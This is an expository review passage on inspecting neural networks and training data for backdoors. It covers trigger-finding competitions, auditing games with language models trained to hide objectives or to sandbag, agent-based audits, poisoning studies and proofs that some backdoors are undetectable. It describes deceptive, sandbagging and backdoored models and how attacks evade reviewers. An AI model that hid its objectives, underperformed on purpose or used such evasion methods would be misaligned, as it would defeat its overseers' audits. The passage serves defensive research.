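The best method reached 49%, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the results page of a later competition. Assuming people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise a trigger, they recognised about 42% of the triggers. The group that saw everything did best overall, but the margin could have been due to chance.

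No method helped people find the style triggers, although these worked at least 82% of the time. The object triggers worked less than half the time, yet people identified them from pictures that some of the methods produced. So how often a backdoor works does not reliably predict how easily an inspector will find it.

The study also tested whether pictures of individual neurons inside the network help people identify a trigger. For each class that a trigger made the network predict, the researchers doubled the activation of each neuron in the layer before the last, selected the ten that most increased the score for that class, and generated pictures of them. These pictures helped people less than pictures of the output neuron for the class. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and that pictures of ten separate neurons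 show many features unrelated to the trigger.

Even so, the test was easier than real inspection in an important way, because the researchers told each method which class the trigger produced. An inspector with a downloaded network would have to look at ten pictures for each of 1,000 classes, with no list of eight options to choose from. Every question also had a real trigger behind it, so the study couldn't measure how often people see triggers in the pictures from a sound network. On the other hand, the test was harder in that participants could only look at pictures, while an engineer could also run the network to test her suspicions.

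### Four secret triggers

The competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and had two challenges. The first was to beat 49% on the same twelve triggers. The second was to name, by any method, four more triggers that the organisers had secretly planted in the same network.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that an entry by Yun and others set a new record in the first challenge. The entry trained an image generator to make patches that push the network towards the chosen class, and penalised patches that look like that class. Without such a penalty, a program searching for pictures that produce the answer "cicada" may simply draw cicadas. Together, the methods from the competition and the earlier study have helped people find every pasted picture and every object, but the style triggers are still unsolved.

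In the second challenge, entrants had to come up with the answers themselves. A spoon made the network output "lawn mower", a carrot "drum", a chair "coho salmon" and a potted plant "punching bag".

| Entry | Guess for the spoon | Guess for the carrot | Guess for the chair | Guess for the potted plant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and others | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
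| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, which is impressive given that the entrants had no multiple-choice options. The entrants were researchers who could experiment with the network for months. They also seem to have known which four classes to investigate, since the report describes only the triggers as secret until the end.

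The two entries that found all four triggers compared the tampered network with a clean one. TextCAVs measures how much a concept, supplied as a word, affects a network's score for a class. It then ranks words by how much more they affect the tampered network than a clean network for the same task. Yun and others used a clean network to see which classes the tampered one had begun to confuse. The descriptions of the other three entries don't mention a clean network.

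"Boxing gloves" shows why the comparison helps. Gloves naturally go with a punching bag, and the network probably learned the association from ordinary photographs. Prototype Generation reports that its method also tended to bring out such natural features and obscure the triggers. A developer who adapts a famous network can often get a trusted copy for comparison, but a specialised model from an unknown source may have no clean counterpart.

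### Mapping what a network associates with a class

The map in Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), *Rethinking interpretation*, covers a whole class instead of one photograph, so an inspector who has no photograph with the trigger can still use it.

The program builds up a pattern ν, the size of an image, starting from black. At each step it subtracts ν from a batch of 128 photographs and calculates how they would have to change for the network to favour the class. It uses the average of these changes to update ν, then shrinks ν if it has grown too large:

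ν ← ν × min(1, η / ‖ν‖)

Here ‖ν‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values in the pattern, and η is the largest size allowed. The limit prevents the program from succeeding by making a few values extreme, so the change has to spread across many pixels, and recognisable shapes appear. A further stage removes noise.

Akhtar and Jalwana searched for planted faults in three VGG-16 networks that they had compromised themselves. One network classified any photograph containing the Nike logo as "castle", and its maps for "castle" showed a visible outline of the logo. They used only visible triggers and say their study doesn't cover invisible ones.

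The researchers knew which class to map and what shape to look for, so this was a demonstration rather than a blind test, and they report no trial with other viewers. A person who expects a logo may see one in a tangle of castle walls. One map took about 19 minutes on a powerful graphics card, so mapping all 1,000 classes once would take about 13 days. Somebody would then have to look through the maps without knowing whether any contained a trigger.

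### Teams that search a language model

Faults in a language model are often patterns of behaviour, which no single picture can show. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores from the automatic graders used in training, including by exploiting the graders' errors, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

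*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. The successful teams searched the training data, studied the model's answers to unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each ideally standing for one idea, so it serves the same purpose as a neuron display. Because the three teams had both the weights and the data, their success doesn't show which of the two mattered more. The game also didn't include a model without a planted fault.

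*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, also included models with no planted fault. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than the model is able to. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a hidden signal appeared in the input, much as a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. The other three had no planted fault, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while working through a problem. A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours looking for the sandbagging models. In a later phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

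| Model | Truth | Team's estimate that it was sandbagging, phase one | Estimate after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

In phase one the team flagged one of the two faulty models and all three sound ones. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was faulty. Their success with Oak, the other faulty model, was partly luck, because they gave a 75% chance that it was underperforming on the test where it was, and a 92% chance for another test where it was not.

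In phase two the team caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but wrongly cleared Oak. Two of the five verdicts were now right, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses. The team ran out of time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the test that mattered. Taylor and colleagues think this training would probably have corrected both verdicts.

Much of the trouble came from false alarms. The odd habits made harmless models look suspicious and confused the team's probes, which were meant to detect deception from a model's activations. The probes had correctly flagged sandbagging in one model, but the team didn't know how often they were wrong and gave them little weight. An earlier trial, in which the planters made little effort to hide the faults, went much better. Reading the models' answers mostly worked, though one sandbagging model still went undetected.

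Removing the fault was easier than finding it. When Taylor and colleagues trained the faulty models on a single correct answer from a test, both regained their full performance on that test. Some sound models improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to remove a fault may not need to know whether the model had one. One searching team and ten models across the two games are too few to estimate hit rates reliably.

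### Repeating the search with AI agents

Human teams are scarce, and nobody can search blind for the same fault again after learning what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent to search instead. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

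The agent could chat with the model and, in most set-ups, had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set-up and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten was right. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes many text openings for the target model to continue | 58.0% |
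| Chat, and a helper that gets the target model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that writes the first words of the target model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a method that pushes the target model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read the model's activations helped with some models, but sparse autoencoders added little overall. Some tools made the agent worse at finding the planted fault. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false reports.

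The agents also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the format of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check an idea but hard to think of the right one.

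The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, where most tools did worse than chat alone. An inspector doesn't know which method an attacker used, so she can't know which figure applies. The agent doing the searching was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do better. But ten guesses per run is generous, and every model had a planted fault, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

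Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, a model misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. An AI agent had to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations had all helped in earlier games with planted faults, but here the agent did no better with any of them than when it only read the conversation.

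The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour. But in cases where the concept did cause the behaviour, a judging model found an explicit statement of this in one tool's output only 0.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agent run its own experiments, as an inspector could, and predicting the effect of a change is a different task from searching for a fault. Still, a tool's record on planted faults is weak evidence that it will work on anything else.

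### Automatic detectors

Programs that look for backdoors don't tire, and they can search for triggers that people can't see. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on defences against backdoors. Some of these defences look for poisoned records, some examine a finished model, and some try to remove a backdoor.

The published results often look excellent, but most come from easy tests. Over 73% of the defences were tried on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. Most tests used visible patches and wrong labels, which an attentive person might also notice, and hardly any included an attacker who knew about the defence. In more than 3,000 experiments, Abad and colleagues found that the same defence could do well in one set-up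 and badly in another, and that defences did substantially worse on harder data and against stealthier attacks. They also complain that researchers report too little about what a defence does when there is no attack. False alarms are therefore under-reported in studies of automatic detectors, as they are in studies of people.

One of the nine methods that Casper and colleagues compared, TABOR, comes from this field. It reconstructs the trigger of a suspected backdoor, and its designers had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels. Its pictures of the larger ImageNet triggers were almost useless to people. But a program might still detect from TABOR's calculations that a class is unusually easy to trigger, even if the picture is unreadable.

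None of these studies gave the same models to people and to automatic detectors, so they can't show which would find more. Casper and colleagues deliberately used triggers that people can recognise. If the trigger were invisible, a person would have nothing to name, which would leave only the detector.

### Naming a fault and judging whether it matters

When a detector finds that some pattern makes a network answer "castle", somebody still has to work out what the pattern is. In the 2023 study, people were better at this than CLIP, a program that matches pictures with text. The researchers also tried to automate the naming completely, using one program to caption the pictures and the ChatGPT of the time to summarise the captions. This system recognised cats and children but missed what mattered about a set of red cars. AI models have improved a lot since then, and with the best tool, the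 agents in *AuditBench* named the planted behaviour in more than half their runs. People probably have less of an advantage now.

Deciding whether a fault matters may be the more lasting job, because untampered networks also contain many strange associations. Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to search one such network and found that adding a picture of a cat can make it label an envelope a "carton", and that adding a picture of young children can make it label a tandem a "tricycle". They tested 5,000 pairs of classes that the network easily confuses. For all but one pair, they found a real image patch that changed the network's answer from the first class to the second for at least one photograph. An inspector who treated every such patch as a backdoor would reject sound networks too.

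Someone who knows what the network is for can rank these findings. An error involving a cat on an envelope hardly matters, but a car that mistakes a person's coat for a traffic light could kill someone. The researchers therefore searched for patches that make clothing look like vehicles or traffic signs to the network. Only one of 1,000 patches worked on at least half the photographs, which suggests a small risk, but how much risk is acceptable depends on the use. None of these studies tested how well people judge which findings are serious. People can get this wrong, as in the sandbagging game, where the searchers mistook double negatives and a habit of switching languages for signs of something serious.

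## Calculations and proofs: the limits of inspection

An inspector who recognises every poisoned record she opens can still miss an attack, because she may never open one. Simple arithmetic gives the probability of this and the share of her warnings that will be correct. Mathematical proofs also establish limits on what anyone can learn by examining a model.

### Meeting a poisoned document by chance

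Suppose an attacker has placed 250 poisoned documents among the 10 million that will train a language model, and a reviewer reads 10,000 documents picked at random. Each document has a 0.001 chance of being in her sample, so the chance that she meets at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

If she can recognise only 40% of the poisoned documents, 0.0004 replaces 0.001 in the formula, and her chance of catching one falls to about 10%.

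To have a 95% chance of recognising one, she would need to read about 298,000 documents. At a minute each, that would take nearly 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Finding one might be enough, because a program could then search the whole collection for similar text.

### How many documents an attacker needs

These odds would be much better if attackers had to poison a fixed share of the training data, as earlier research assumed. At a share of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 documents would contain about ten poisoned ones, however large the collection, so the reviewer would almost certainly see at least one.

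Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and most of the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to make the models write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They saw no successful attack with 100 documents. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

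The table shows what this means for a reviewer who reads 10,000 documents. The last column assumes that clean documents average 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), as the poisoned ones did.

| Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents | Chance that the sample contains one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 30% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 10% |
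| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 3% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.6% |

The extra clean text did not protect the larger models, but it would make the poison harder for a reviewer to find.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two experiments. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the attack succeeded.

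Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors, in models with at most 13 billion parameters. They didn't check whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Each of their gibberish documents began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens, so a reviewer who opened one would have seen that something was wrong, though she might have taken it for a damaged web page.

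The near-constant number does not hold for every kind of poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the success of an attack that gives a model a hidden preference depended on the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a similar pattern for poison that shifts a model's opinions. In the smallest model (65 million parameters), the preference for the attacker's favoured answer rose by 3 percentage points when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned and by 18.6 points when 0.1% were. Instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) then removed over 85% of the effect in the two largest models, but only about 60% in the smallest.

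An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general also needs to poison a larger share of its training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse poisoned models predicted clean text, and found that this decline, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ. Here ε is the poisoned share, not a perturbation size, and C and a depend on the model and the length of its training. A reviewer who reads a random sample is much more likely to catch such an attack than a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents, which she will probably miss.

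### When most flags are wrong

A reviewer who looks at everything has a different problem. Suppose 10,000 images include 100 altered ones, and an inspector has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. She flags 70 of the altered images and 990 of the 9,900 unaltered ones, so only about 7% of her flags are right. In general, if h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of altered items, the share of flags that are right is

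hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

The table applies the formula to the same inspector and 10,000 images.

| Altered images | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 3,500 | 500 | 88% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 700 | 900 | 44% |
| 100 (1%) | 70 | 990 | 7% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 7 | 999 | 0.7% |

In perception experiments, often 50% or more of the images were altered. An inspector who did well in one could do as well at work, where altered images may be much rarer, and still be wrong about nearly everything she flagged. If 1% of images are altered, her false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.7% for half of her flags to be right, and few people in the experiments came close to that.

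A second inspector with the same rates could recheck the 1,060 flagged images. She would keep 49 of the 70 altered images and 99 of the 990 others, so about a third of the remaining flags would be right, but she would wrongly clear 21 altered images that the first inspector had caught. This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, although an odd-looking photograph would probably mislead both.

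How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged items. Investigating 1,060 images is a lot of work, but deleting them removes a tenth of the dataset, which a developer with plenty of data may accept. Deleting only some of the poison may also be enough to stop an attack. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 did not, so removing 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack. But reviewers would have had to read the whole collection, and an attacker who expected this could plant 625 documents so that 250 remained.

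### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Reading more documents or training inspectors better would improve these odds, but for some backdoors planted in a model, no amount of skill would help.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's own tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The paper proves that the bank may have no way to detect this.

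Their definition of "undetectable" compares two models, h from honest training and h̃ from training by the attacker. An inspection procedure D examines a model and either flags it or passes it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every D that runs in a reasonable time,

P(D flags h̃) − P(D flags h) ≈ 0

The first term is the inspector's hit rate and the second is her false-alarm rate. The proof therefore shows that every inspector flags tampered and untampered models equally often, which puts her on the diagonal of the ROC curve. A "reasonable time" grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

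One of the proof's two versions covers any model, but only against an inspector who can send inputs and read the answers. Like much of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. In this version, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the backdoor from someone who can read the model's weights.

In the other version, the inspector has full access, including every weight and all the training data, and still cannot tell the two models apart. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including some that underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Displaying the neurons does not get around the proof, because a program calculates the display from the weights. To do better than guessing, a person would have to see a pattern in the display that no efficient program could compute.

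### What the proof leaves open

The full-access version covers only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of neurons between input and output. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Developers usually train deep networks in many small steps, and it is an open question whether this type of backdoor could survive such training. Anyone who sees one altered input beside its original also learns the secret and can alter other inputs in the same way.

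Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that one of the full-access backdoors from 2022 gives the attacker no real advantage, because an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples without the key. They then prove that some deep networks can contain a backdoor that lets its owner turn any input into a different one with almost the same output. The proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range.

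The guarantee holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. Her hit rate can exceed her false-alarm rate by at most about √(m/n), where the first layer compresses n numbers into m. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, the gap would be about one percentage point, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. She could find pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, but honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, so finding one would not show that a network had been tampered with.

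Neither proof covers an attacker who can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker cannot get the same protection if the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels. If training on 10,000 labelled examples produces a model that reacts to the right inputs, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

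Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One easily learned rule depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. The attacker's models applied it correctly to 86–94% of new inputs, and the defender's models to 85–93%. With a much harder rule, the attacker's models memorised most of the training examples, but both sides' models were right on only about half of new inputs, the rate expected from guessing.

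The defender in this proof has labelled examples of the trigger, which an inspector with a downloaded model lacks. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. In one experiment, Kaneko got the examples by searching the model for likely triggers with an existing program. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings of text. When it was three to eight strings that had to appear together, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels, and with ten strings the method mostly failed.

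### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer who can make any backdoor harmless may not need to know whether a model has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody has seen.

One example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, then asks for the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If she repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, it will almost always be 50, and she never has to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

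This works because addition has a known structure, which lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The proofs for machine-learning models likewise require the true answers to be close to certain mathematical functions, such as a weighted sum of the inputs. No such formula describes whether a photograph shows a stop sign, so the method does not yet apply to most of the models that people inspect.

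### Whether inspection can keep pace

Human inspection may fall behind attackers even if people catch some of today's attacks. Attackers who know what an inspection tool displays can adjust their attacks until nothing looks odd. Reviewers can check only so many items a day, while datasets keep growing. Developers also build each tool around attacks they already know, so it may not help reviewers detect new ones.

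The claim about adapting attackers is at least partly true, since Geirhos and colleagues could make a neuron's feature visualisation show almost any picture they liked. But an attack that escapes one check may show up in another. Abad and colleagues cite WaNet, a backdoor attack that is hard to see in the pixels but leaves traces in the network's activations, while Adap-blend is hard to detect in the activations but not in the pixels. An inspector who checks both is harder to fool but could still miss Grond, which is hard to detect in the pixels, the activations and the weights.

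Nobody knows how often attackers who adapt would succeed against people, because the studies with human inspectors included no such attackers. Tests of automatic defences include them more often than Abad and colleagues suggest in their introduction. By their own count, about 58% of the papers consider an attacker who adapts. Only nine of the papers measure how well the attacks were hidden.

Limited capacity is a serious objection to inspecting text and images from the web. It matters much less for a hospital with 5,000 scans, which one person could check in 14 hours at ten seconds each, or for a developer examining one downloaded network. Inspection may still fail in these cases because people can't see the tampering. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks. They missed over 86% of the poisoned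 images that had altered content and correct labels, a problem that hiring more annotators would not have solved.

The makers of most neuron displays tested them on only one or two known attacks. Automatic defences have the same weakness. According to Abad and colleagues, the newest of the five attacks that researchers most often use to test them dates from 2021. This is a reason to distrust old tests of any defence, whether it relies on software or people. Some tools don't depend on a particular attack. In the contest to find secret triggers in an image network, entrants succeeded with general methods for finding what influences a class.

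### What it costs the attacker to hide

Against an undefended model, an attack can stay invisible and lose almost none of its strength, as the bird survey and the bland trigger sentences of Chen and colleagues showed. So the objection that an attacker who must stay invisible has to use a weaker attack does not always hold.

Attacks become harder when the model has some protection of its own, as the robust bird network showed. A 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues analysed another protection, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This cancels the effect of any change that is small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can make a larger change, but a person or another check is then more likely to notice it. With more noise, the attacker must make larger changes, but the model also becomes less accurate on ordinary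 inputs.

Poisoning attacks also have limits. An attacker who plants too few documents fails, and Kaneko's proof shows that an attacker also fails by relying on labels to plant a rule that nobody could learn.

### What a person might notice

When an attack differs from a detector's training examples, the detector can miss it, but a person may still notice that something makes no sense. The best evidence for this is the phishing study by Yuan and colleagues, whose participants recognised most of the pages that had fooled a commercial detector.

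But a person can notice an oddity only when the attack changes something she finds meaningful. She has no expectations about the last digit of a pixel's value or the thousandth weight in a layer. Looking for oddities also leads to false alarms, as it did in the sandbagging game.

### Software that sorts first, and records of origin

Software could reduce the load by choosing what people look at. Han and colleagues propose a method that starts with a small set of images that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. A network then compares every other image with this set and removes those that most resemble the poisoned ones. In tests on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the researchers planted 500 poisoned images aimed at a single target image. The method found at least 480 of them in every such test and discarded less than 2% of the data, so roughly half or more of the discarded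 images were poisoned. In the earlier calculation, where 1% of the images were also poisoned, only 7% of the inspector's flags were right.

Somebody still has to find the first poisoned examples in the dataset under attack. Han and colleagues suggest that experts could find them while investigating an incident. Finding them through routine inspection would be hard if people miss 86% of such images.

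Many other defences start with a set of images that experts have certified as clean, and inspection may fail here too. Suppose that 1% of a dataset is poisoned and an expert draws 100 images at random. The chance that at least one is poisoned is 63%. If she recognises and removes 14% of the poisoned images, the chance that at least one remains is still 58%. According to the study that Han and colleagues cite, a single poisoned image among 100 made one such defence perform worse than a random baseline.

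Records of where data came from, which Wang and colleagues recommended for X-rays, don't depend on anyone's eyesight. They also let reviewers check sources instead of individual documents. Suppose that 10 million documents come from 50,000 websites, and the attacker's 250 are all on his own site. A reviewer who reads one document from each site is certain to read a poisoned one, compared with a 71% chance if she reads 50,000 documents at random. Checking by site loses this advantage if the attacker spreads his documents over 250 large, respectable sites.

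A trusted source can also contain bad data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical training collection. That is over 1,600 times the share that was enough to poison their largest models. They add that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. A record of origin would then list a trusted supplier. Draganov and colleagues found that none of 11 data filters reliably stopped their attack, while audits of the finished model sometimes revealed it. They recommend combining records of origin with checks on the dataset as a whole and audits after training.
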